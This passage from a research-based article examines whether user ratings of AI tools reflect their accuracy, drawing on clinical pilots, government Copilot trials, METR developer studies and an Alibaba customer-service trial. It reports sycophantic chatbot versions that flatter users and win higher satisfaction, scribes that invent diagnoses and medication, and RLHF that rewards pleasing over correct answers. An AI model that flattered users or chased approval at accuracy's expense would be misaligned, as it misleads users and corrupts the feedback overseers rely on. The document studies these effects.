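|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI answers | 4.26 | 4.03 |
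| Inaccurate AI answers | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors' answers | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Accurate AI answers received higher ratings than inaccurate ones, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings for inaccurate AI answers were at least as high as those for doctors' answers, with no statistically significant differences between the two. The ratings reflected accuracy slightly, but not enough for a reader to rely on them to avoid bad advice.

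An AI's manner can affect how satisfied users are with it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked with several versions of an AI, including an objective one and two sycophantic ones, which flattered or agreed with the user. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the AI's ordinary version. Both sycophantic versions also scored higher than the objective one. These ratings compare conversational styles and do not show which version was most often right. But a lawyer might similarly give a lower rating to a tool that contradicts their reading of a contract, even when that reading is wrong.

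People who review transcripts of other users' conversations may do no better. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel rated 150 conversations in which AI agents tried to complete tasks with verifiable outcomes for simulated users. The panel's satisfaction ratings had a correlation of −0.15 with success, which could be due to chance. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return did not predict success any better. The agent had failed in 57.5 percent of the conversations that the panel rated highly, but this figure is hard to interpret without the failure rate for all 150.

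A panel's ratings are also a doubtful substitute for users' own. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Three reviewers read the transcripts and rated them from the user's point of view. They largely agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but much less with the users (0.24). The *GAUGE* result is therefore better evidence against using transcript reviewers to judge success than against asking users.

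### When ratings followed results

Users' own ratings in that collection were somewhat related to success. Among about 5,000 rated conversations, users who completed their tasks gave the highest average rating, 4.17. As in most usability tests, these users could usually see whether they had succeeded. But users can complete a task without doing it well. Users who were already dissatisfied may also have given up early, in which case their low opinion caused the failure rather than the reverse.

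*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) suggests that ratings may be informative only when the tool is already reliable. In its experiment, participants used explanations to work out how an AI made decisions, then predicted what it would decide. The researchers varied how much of each explanation was correct. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the accuracy of their predictions (0.24 at most). Ratings and accuracy were reliably related only when the explanations were completely correct. Explanations that were more correct got somewhat higher ratings on average, but the improvement in participants' predictions was much larger.

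If this applies more widely, ratings could help identify which users understand a sound tool, but they could not show that the tool is sound. The legal department would have to check the summariser's accuracy first.

People can also misjudge a tool's accuracy when its errors are easy to see. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which people corrected software that marked faces in photographs. A missed face is easy to see, but correcting the errors drew so much attention to them that participants thought the system was less accurate than it was. A department that asked its staff to log every mistake in a summary might find more errors but form an unfairly low opinion of the tool.

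Users also need to notice the errors that matter. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) randomly assigned people to search with an AI tool or a traditional search engine. Most people with the AI tool were both quick and accurate. Most of those who made a mistake did so on a single question that the researchers had designed to be difficult. A user can notice the time saved on every question but may never learn that one answer was wrong. Their rating of the whole session could then be fair to the tool's speed and most of its answers without showing the kind of question on which it fails.

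Feedback and expertise should help users notice such errors. But Jones and colleagues measured how feedback affected reliance, and Deslauriers and colleagues' evidence on expertise came from physics teaching. Neither study shows that feedback or expertise makes ratings of an AI tool more accurate. To test this directly, researchers could give experts and novices the same tool, tell half of each group which of its answers were wrong, and compare all the users' ratings with their scores.

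## Usability scores in pilots of clinical AI tools

Hospitals and clinics often pilot an AI tool before deciding whether to adopt it, and researchers routinely use the SUS in these pilots. Six recent pilots cover a wide range of tools and users.

Two of the studies concern skin disease. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* (Helenason, Ekström and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a phone-based aid that examines a magnified photograph of a mole and reports whether melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can be ruled out. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for dermatology* (Callens, Drame and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of doctors in Martinique about Dermagic, an online guide to skin conditions and treatments. Dermagic does not yet use AI, which makes it a useful comparison.

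Engan, Landstad and colleagues studied an AI scribe in Norway that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record (*AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 2026). Russ, Mross and colleagues invited patients into a cabin where an avatar asked about their symptoms and software suggested a diagnosis (*Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, 2025). Oh, Kim and Jang had intensive care nurses operate a monitor that predicts cardiac arrest (*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, 2026). Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues asked three language models whether people needed a legal guardian (*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, 2026).

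| Tool | Raters | SUS score | Did researchers measure the accuracy of the output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cabin (Russ) | 20 patients | 90.6 | No | – |
| Dermatology guide, no AI (Callens) | 64 doctors | 87.7 | No | – |
| Melanoma aid (Helenason) | 15 doctors | 84.8 | Only doctors' decisions, in a separate test with 25 doctors | 44.4% correct without the aid, 58.0% with it |
| Rehabilitation scribe (Engan) | 30 clinicians | 78.3 | No, but users rated its notes | 4.3 out of 5 |
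| Legal capacity models (Aydogan) | 2 specialists | 72.4 | Yes, against a medical board | 79.5 to 86.3% agreement |
| Intensive care monitor (Oh) | 22 nurses | 67.3 | No, but they measured task completion | 90% of tasks completed |

Most of these researchers set out to learn whether people would accept the tool, not to measure its accuracy. That is a sensible early question, since a tool helps no one if nobody uses it. Russ and colleagues state that their findings are limited to feasibility and perception. *TeleGlaukos*, a pilot of a system for monitoring glaucoma patients at home, reports a score of 79.4 and does not claim that the system's AI component is effective.

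*Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* reports a usability score of 81.3 from 15 radiologists and trainees, and concludes that such scores "confirm" that the tool can provide "clinically viable" decision support. Supporting that conclusion would require tests of the tool's diagnoses.

Readers can also mistake a reliability rating for a measure of accuracy. Callens and colleagues call Dermagic reliable and report an average reliability score of 4.42 out of 5. That score came from doctors' answers to questions such as whether the site carried advertising, documented its sources and offered free registration. None of the questions tested whether doctors who used it reached the right diagnosis. Dermagic's accuracy matters because 84 percent of the doctors said that the guide allowed them to seek less advice from dermatologists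 and other specialists.

### What 84.8 conveys about the melanoma aid

The melanoma aid's usability score and the accuracy figures come from different exercises. Fifteen primary care doctors tried the aid in a consultation with a simulated patient, then filled in the SUS, giving individual scores from 72.5 to 97.5. In a separate, anonymous online survey, 25 doctors decided from images of skin lesions whether to send the patient home or to either remove the lesion or refer the patient. They judged nine images without the AI's recommendation and another nine with it.

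The published percentages correspond to these numbers of decisions:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas removed or referred (sensitivity) | 23 of 42 (54.8%) | 41 of 45 (91.1%) |
| Harmless lesions sent home (specificity) | 61 of 147 (41.5%) | 75 of 155 (48.4%) |
| All correct decisions | 84 of 189 (44.4%) | 116 of 200 (58.0%) |

With the aid, doctors missed a melanoma in 4 of 45 decisions, compared with 19 of 42 without it. But they chose removal or referral in 80 of the 155 decisions about harmless lesions. The overall accuracy of 58 percent does not distinguish between these two kinds of mistake. A doctor who sent every patient home would have been right in 77.5 percent of the same 200 decisions but would have missed every melanoma.

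The score of 84.8 means that doctors found the aid quick and simple, which they confirmed in interviews. A developer could reasonably infer that doctors would be willing to take the photograph and read the answer. But no one could tell from the score that the aid might help more with melanomas than with harmless lesions, or that half of the patients with harmless lesions might have an unnecessary procedure or referral. The 15 doctors had seen the aid used on a simulated patient, so they had almost no evidence of how often it was right.

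The doctors knew this. One said the aid worked well, then added, "But I hope I can trust it of course." Several wanted a good clinical trial before relying on it.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence. Each set of nine images contained only two melanomas, and Helenason and colleagues acknowledge that using different sets makes the comparison less reliable. If the two melanomas in the second set were easier to recognise, sensitivity would have risen even without the AI.

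The figures also do not show how well doctors caught the AI's errors, because they do not separate right recommendations from wrong ones. In earlier computer tests, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 65 percent. If it did as well on these nine images, doctors matched it on melanomas but did worse on harmless lesions, presumably because they overruled some correct advice. This fits Helenason and colleagues' finding that doctors often kept to their own judgement.

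### When users rate the output themselves

The Norwegian clinicians had more experience of their tool. They used the scribe for about four weeks, and in the last week each rated one of its notes. The notes scored 4.6 out of 5 for comprehensibility, 4.1 for accuracy and 3.9 for thoroughness, so the clinicians rated the content somewhat lower than the readability. In a separate questionnaire, 7 of 30 disagreed that they had "no problem" with the quality of the output.

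SUS scores correlated with clinicians' opinions of output quality at 0.486, so the two shared about 24 percent of their variation. With only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.72. More importantly, both measures are opinions from the same people in the same survey, so the correlation is not evidence of criterion validity.

Another result suggests a halo effect. Clinicians' opinions of output quality correlated much more strongly (0.832) with how far they felt the scribe helped them listen and attend to their patients. However, clinicians who got better notes from the scribe may have felt freer to stop taking their own.

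Some problems appeared in the written comments but not in the average scores. One clinician reported that the scribe sometimes recorded medication that nobody had mentioned in the session. Engan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not independently check the notes, so they could not tell how often this happened.

### Pilots with both ratings and results

Aydogan and colleagues did have a standard to compare their models with. In 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital, a board of three specialists had recommended whether the person needed a guardian and on what legal ground. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet a summary of each case and the relevant law, and each model chose one of five outcomes.

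All three models agreed with the board in at least 92 percent of the cases where it recommended guardianship because of mental illness or disability. They did far worse on the 27 cases under Article 408, which covers people who ask for a guardian because of old age, disability or serious illness. Two models got 8 of these right and the third got 6. They often recommended guardianship for mental illness instead, which does not depend on the person's own request. The summaries did not mention whether the person had asked for a guardian, so the models lacked a legally decisive fact.

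Two forensic specialists reviewed a sample of 60 cases with the AI's help and rated its usability before they saw the board's answers. Their average SUS score of 72.4 covers both the strong and the weak results. If the specialists rated each case separately, the researchers could have compared the ratings for right and wrong recommendations, but they published only the average.

Other checks in the same study also gave little information about accuracy. Specialists judged 84 percent of the models' explanations adequate, and safety checks flagged only 4 of the 702 recommendations, although 121 of the 702 differed from the board's.

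The specialists changed their first recommendation in 6.7 percent of reviews with AI and 13.3 percent without it. Aydogan and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that decisions were more consistent. It could also mean that the AI discouraged the specialists from reconsidering. The published results do not show whether the changes made decisions better or worse. The specialists also reviewed the cases without AI first, so they may have changed their recommendations less often with AI because they had seen the cases before.

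Records of which suggestions users accept are ambiguous for the same reason. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports that ten physicians gave a system a usability score of 76.8. They adopted 297 of its 400 suggestions, modified 96 and rejected 7. They modified 62 percent of its medication recommendations, so they were not approving everything. But whether seven rejections were too few depends on how many suggestions were wrong.

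In the intensive care pilot, 22 nurses rated the monitor on two satisfaction surveys. The SUS score was 67.3, just below the usual average of 68. On the second survey, the nurses rated the usefulness of each function, and the average was 4.5 out of 5, equivalent to 87.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital could therefore describe the monitor as ordinary or excellent, depending on which survey it quoted.

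The nurses' performance suggests that the lower score was the better guide. They completed 90 percent of tasks overall, but 12 of the 22 failed to set the levels at which the monitor warns of a possible cardiac arrest, because the button was hard to see. Six failed the task of identifying how serious an alarm was and reading the patient's breathing rate, which the researchers had classed as critical. Hard-to-see buttons and confusing alarms are the kind of fault that the SUS should pick up. Oh and colleagues left the separate question of whether the monitor's predictions were right to other studies.

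### Counting the errors in AI-written notes

In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues counted the errors that six commercial scribes made when played recordings of four simulated consultations. They compared the scribes' notes with full transcripts and with notes that doctors had written. All six scribes left something out, and some lost important detail, for instance by reducing a "Colles fracture", a particular break of the wrist, to "fracture". The researchers still rated three scribes' notes good and three excellent, by which they meant better than the others, not free of errors.

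The researchers also rated how easy each scribe was to access and how well it connected to patient records. Two scribes did well on both features and on their notes. But the scribe rated most convenient wrote notes that were only good, and it had trouble telling more than two speakers apart. Another connected poorly to patient records but wrote excellent notes. The scribe with the most subscribers, about 21,000, was the fastest to start and to produce a note, but it repeatedly omitted relevant details of patients' lives and included part of an unrelated interruption. Convenience did not guarantee a good note in this comparison, though six products are too few to establish a pattern and the ratings came from researchers, not users.

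In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, check 356 AI-generated notes from their own consultations. The physicians found omissions in 18 percent, invented information in 11.5 percent, and real information that the AI scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3 percent. In 19 notes (5.3 percent), they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

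These physicians were not independent reviewers and could report only the errors they noticed, so the true number may be higher. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 143 (15 percent) unchanged. This does not necessarily mean they were careless, since physicians found no fault with 68 percent of the notes they checked.

Serious errors at this rate would be easy to miss in a pilot like the Norwegian one, where each clinician rated a single note. If that scribe made serious errors as often as the one in California, about 28 of the 30 rated notes would contain none. The clinicians could then fairly give the notes high marks, even though a doctor who used the scribe for 20 notes a day would get a note with a serious error about once a day.

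A tool can also receive a favourable overall rating while making more errors of a particular kind. Engan and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written notes received quality ratings broadly similar to those of physicians' notes, although 31 percent of the AI's notes contained invented content, compared with 20 percent of the physicians'. Because human notes also contain errors, an AI scribe's error count is more informative when compared with that of the people it would replace.

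Clinicians cannot notice some errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreting mistakes. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of these mistakes into their notes. Of the 10 mistakes in which the interpreter misreported the patient's words, they carried over 8 and 10. Such a note would match what a doctor who does not speak the patient's language heard, so the doctor would have no reason to give the scribe a lower rating.

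Error rates vary widely with the task and the tool. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video and audio to document medication histories in simulated consultations. Of 2,160 pieces of information, 46 were wrong, or about 2 percent. In one of these errors, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy, so a low error rate does not rule out a dangerous mistake.

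Pilots often leave this checking to users. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes, and the paper argues that independent validation is difficult because companies keep their algorithms secret. But Ha and colleagues needed only recordings and reliable notes to compare the output with, not access to the algorithms. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes another independent test, in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace, but a scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the splint.

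Buyers have good reason to run such tests. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found these errors. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

### Why the pilots cannot show whether scores predict accuracy

A pilot of one tool yields one average usability score and, at best, one accuracy figure, but a correlation needs many such pairs. Combining the pilots in the table would not help much, because only two of them have accuracy figures, and those measure different things. A language model agreed with a medical board 86 percent of the time, and doctors using a melanoma aid were right 58 percent of the time, but the higher figure does not show that the language model does its job better.

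Researchers need a rating and a result from each person to find out whether people who rate a tool highly also do better work with it. The melanoma pilot has ratings from one exercise and results from another, and the legal pilot had only two raters. The intensive care pilot recorded both for 22 nurses, but its results show whether the nurses could operate the monitor, not whether the monitor's predictions were right or whether the nurses would have noticed a wrong one.

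Most pilots are also too small. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation of 0.24 between end-of-test ratings and task completion. Researchers would need about 134 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and the largest pilot in the table had 64.

Uniformly high ratings make the problem worse because they cannot reflect differences in anything else, which is known as a ceiling effect. This happened in the emergency department, where all 20 patients strongly agreed that the cabin was easy to use and the middle half of the scores lay between 90 and 97.5. But only 12 of the same 20 patients agreed that the information they received was of high quality, and 2 would not recommend the cabin.

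The choice of participants probably raises the scores too. Five of the 25 patients whom Russ and colleagues approached declined. Engan and colleagues relied on volunteers from a single company. Callens and colleagues surveyed only doctors who had already used Dermagic, and just over half replied. More than a third of those who replied were dermatologists, and the guide came from the local hospital's dermatology department. People who dislike a new tool, or AI in general, are less likely to appear in any of these samples.

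Collecting a usability rating and an accuracy score from the same person is a better design and not much harder to run. *Aggregating Patient Safety and Status Information in the Electronic Health Record* describes a plan to test software that helps intensive care staff decide when patients are ready to move. Each clinician will judge six scenarios with known answers and then fill in the SUS. With only six scenarios, each clinician's accuracy score will be coarse, so the researchers would need many clinicians to detect a weak correlation between accuracy and SUS ratings. If they also made the software give wrong advice in some scenarios, they could find out whether the clinicians who rated it highest were the least likely to notice the errors.

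## Workplace trials

In a workplace trial, staff use a tool for weeks on their own work. Their opinions rest on more experience than those of people in laboratory experiments, who usually answer questions that researchers have chosen. Staff also have more reason to check the output, because a mistake can reach a colleague or a customer, while little depends on the result of a laboratory task. But in real work there is seldom a known correct answer to compare the output with, so organisations often ask the users how good it was.

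### Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In late 2024 the British government began trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a three-month trial with 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers 1,000 licences in that department. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) covers 3,549 licences. Both departments also took part in the cross-government trial, so the three evaluations are not independent.

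| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who responded | 7,115 | 300 | 1,716 |
| Satisfaction | 7.7 out of 10 | 72% satisfied | Job satisfaction 0.56 points above non-users' (7-point scale) |
| Time saved, as users estimated it | 26 minutes a day | Up to 1.3 hours a task, but a loss on some tasks | 19 minutes a day |
| Evidence on output quality | Users' comments | Blind scores from 11 sessions | Users' ratings, 0.49 points above non-users' (7-point scale) |

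The Government Digital Service wanted to know, among other things, whether AI tools improve the quality of work, but its method did not include scoring any output. Some users commented that their work had improved, and others worried about incorrect information. Users reported their daily time savings by choosing from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and arrived at 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. They describe these savings as self-reported and advise reading them alongside other research.

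The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group of 2,535 staff without Copilot and adjusted for differences in jobs, demographics and enthusiasm for AI. This design is better for testing whether Copilot users feel differently from similar colleagues. But staff rated the quality of their work on a scale from "completely dissatisfied" to "completely satisfied", so this too was a measure of satisfaction. The department acknowledges that it had no objective measures and that people tend to give positive answers.

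*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a similar result from another organisation's trial of Copilot. Staff judged the correctness and completeness of the output themselves and rated it favourably on average. Administrative staff at first gave the output higher ratings than scientific staff did. Copilot may have been better at administrative work, or scientific staff may have noticed more of its errors, and ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

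The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70 percent of its licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked them all to keep a one-week diary of what they used Copilot for. Of the 300 people whose diaries it analysed, 72 percent were satisfied and fewer than 1 percent were dissatisfied. Another 19 percent skipped the question, so about 89 percent of those who gave an opinion were satisfied. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between volunteers and randomly chosen staff, which is some evidence that volunteers' enthusiasm did not produce the high score. But only about 54 diaries came from the random group, and most licence holders returned no diary at all.

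The diaries also show how much an estimate of time saved depends on the definition. If someone spends an hour making images with Copilot that would have taken two and a half hours by hand, a simple comparison gives a saving of an hour and a half. But the department counted the hour as a loss if the person would never have made the images without Copilot or did not use them. This adjustment changed the average for generating images from 1.5 hours saved per task to 0.5 hours lost, and reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. In the cross-government trial, which made no such adjustment, users estimated that Copilot saved them 9 minutes when scheduling meetings. In the department's adjusted figures, scheduling took 0.6 hours longer.

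The department found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive, and the six colleagues without licences whom it consulted had not noticed any improvement. It also says that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it, so this is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

### What happened when someone scored the work

The department also observed 11 sessions in which staff with and without Copilot carried out invented tasks while sharing their screens. Some analysed a set of data in Excel and presented the results on a slide. Others summarised two reports and wrote a short email about them. A second researcher, who did not know which people had used Copilot, scored each piece of work from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for quality, meaning its format, tone and presentation. The last column of the table comes from the diaries and shows how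 often users were satisfied with Copilot on the same kind of task.

| Task | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without | Minutes with / without | Satisfied users (diaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 | At least 74% |
| Summarising reports | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 12:37 / 41:34 | At least 74% |
| Making slides | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 | 54% |
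| Analysing data | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 | At least 74% |

- **Emails** took almost the same time either way, and those written with Copilot scored slightly higher for accuracy and clearly higher for quality.
- **Report summaries** improved on every measure, and people with Copilot finished in less than a third of the time.
- **Slides** took nearly eight minutes less with Copilot but were much less accurate, so an evaluation that measured only time would have counted them as a success.
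- **Data analysis** was slower and worse with Copilot, although diary users thought it had saved them time.

Satisfaction matched the scores on three of the four tasks. It was high for emails and summaries, where Copilot did well, and low for slides, where it did badly. The exception was data analysis, where users were satisfied with at least 74 percent of uses even though Copilot scored badly. One possible reason is that users notice an ugly slide more easily than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

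These scores are too few to establish that pattern. Three people did each task with Copilot and two or three did it without, and the department did not assign them at random. Some averages may rest on only two people, since three whole-number scores cannot average 1.5. The diary users were also doing their own work, which may have suited Copilot better than the invented tasks did. The department says to treat the results with caution, but concludes that they show "similar trends" to the diaries and that bias had little effect on users' estimates of time saved. It notes elsewhere that its results for slides and data analysis contradict the diaries.

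These sessions are the only part of the three evaluations in which someone other than the user graded the work. The Department for Work and Pensions overlooks them when it describes the earlier evaluation as based on self-reports without a formal control group.

The Department for Business and Trade also asked whether users had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact. Twenty-two percent had, 43 percent had not and 11 percent were unsure; most of the others did not answer. The department concludes from the diaries and interviews that Copilot's output is "mostly accurate", but says it could not tell whether people who reported no errors had failed to recognise them. Some of the 43 percent may have had few errors to notice, since people who used Copilot only to polish the tone of an email tended to report none. Nobody counted the errors in the output, so the 22 percent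 figure does not show what share of them users caught.

Its figures on checking are ambiguous too. For 51 percent of emails and 48 percent of meeting summaries, users said they spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot. The output may have needed less checking, or users may have relied on it more. Some interviewees admitted they did not review output thoroughly if nobody else would see it, but an interviewee who worked with legal text said "it's important that every word is right".

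### Sixteen programmers who thought they were faster

The Copilot evaluations relied mainly on users' estimates of the time they had saved. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead compared how long people took with and without AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes.

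The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Because the programmers had chosen the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more pieces. When they used AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

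Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their task time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers logged their own times, but Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings, and several other analyses of the data gave a similar slowdown.

The programmers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they were wrong about whether AI made tasks longer or shorter. A survey can fail in the same way if staff rank a tool's answers sensibly but misjudge whether they would do better without it.

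The developers also seemed to review the AI's work critically. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line of code it wrote. People can therefore check a tool's output closely and still misjudge how much the tool helps them.

They may have liked the AI for good reasons. Sixty-nine percent kept using Cursor after the trial, and some said that working with AI took less effort. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that participants explaining their opinions of AI tools made ten favourable and ten unfavourable comments about output quality, but nine favourable and only one unfavourable about efficiency. In a group like this, a high overall score could reflect perceived speed more than good code, and METR's trial showed that developers can misjudge their speed.

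METR's trial measured time, not quality. Other contributors usually reviewed the code before it went into the project. After review, the programmers spent an average of 15 minutes on revisions when they had used AI and 9 when they had not, but this difference could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues thought the code looked about as good either way, but they did not report quality scores. The trial therefore can't show whether satisfied programmers write better or worse code. It adds evidence from experts doing real work to the laboratory evidence that people misjudge their own performance with AI.

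The slowdown itself is a past result. It applied to experts working on large, mature projects they knew well, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they used.

### Why METR's follow-up failed

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) announced in February that the data were unreliable and that it would change the trial's design.

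The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20 percent. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

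In the raw results, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that people have been presenting the 18 percent as METR's new finding, though METR considers it very weak evidence of how much time AI saved. Based on conversations with participants, METR does think that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The missing people and tasks also suggest that the true savings were larger than the raw figures.

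Volunteers may have raised the scores in the Copilot evaluations, as in the clinical pilots. METR's trial, by contrast, asked people to give up a tool for half their tasks, which gave enthusiasts a reason to stay away. Their absence would make the tool look less useful than it was.

METR also found that measuring time can miss differences in the work. Some participants said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had used AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

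### Asking about speed and asking about value

After these difficulties, METR turned to other methods, including a survey. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

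Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of data. The display would have taken much longer to build by hand but is not very important to the project, so the researcher gains a lot of speed and little value. Two of the value questions should have drawn nearly the same answers but did not, so some of the variation comes from the questions themselves.

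METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew the programmers in the first trial had misjudged theirs. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

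Even a more objective method can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) used records of seven of its staff working with Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026 to estimate that AI had made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The author considers this a rough upper limit and believes the true effect on productivity was much smaller, because people do not use AI for everything and might not have done all of those tasks without it. None of these figures measures whether the work was correct.

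### Happier customers with the same problems

The most direct test would have workers rate each piece of AI-assisted work and experts score the same pieces without knowing the ratings. A large trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba came close, though the ratings came from customers and success was measured by whether those customers had to come back. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 customer service agents, all in their first year, who handled about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The agents could send a suggestion as it was, edit it or ignore it.

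Agents with access to the assistant received ratings 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale, where the average was about 3.5. The share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35 percent. These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have raised ratings by 0.184 points.

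But customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days, as 38 percent of them did. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant made conversations quicker and easier but gave agents no new power to settle complaints. The higher ratings therefore reflected better service but not more solved problems, so a manager who used them to judge the assistant's solutions would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

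Repeat contact is an imperfect measure because a customer may give up on an unsolved problem. Customers also rated only about 15 percent of chats. A refund, like a flight booking, has a visible outcome, but customers rated the chat when it ended, perhaps before they could see the outcome.

The results also varied with how well customers had rated the agents before the trial. Among the lowest-rated fifth, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points, with no detectable change in repeat contacts. Among the highest-rated fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points, so in that group the ratings did change in line with the outcome. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant led these agents to switch between chats more often and keep customers waiting. Unless the comparison with agents who had no assistant fully removed it, regression to the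 mean may explain some of the contrast in ratings, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time.

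## User ratings of deployed chatbots, and what happens when models are trained on them

The Alibaba trial used customers' ratings to evaluate the AI assistant, but companies that make chatbots also use ratings to change the product. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the next version to write answers that people would approve of. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can make wrong answers more common or harder to spot.

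### How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot begins as a language model trained on a large body of text. Developers then adjust it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first mark answers as good or bad, or choose the better of two. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how people would judge it. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers need the reward model because people could not rate enough answers themselves.

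When people compare answers in pairs, developers usually turn their choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.405 gives a 60 percent chance. The scores reflect what raters prefer, whether because it is correct or because it is pleasant to read.

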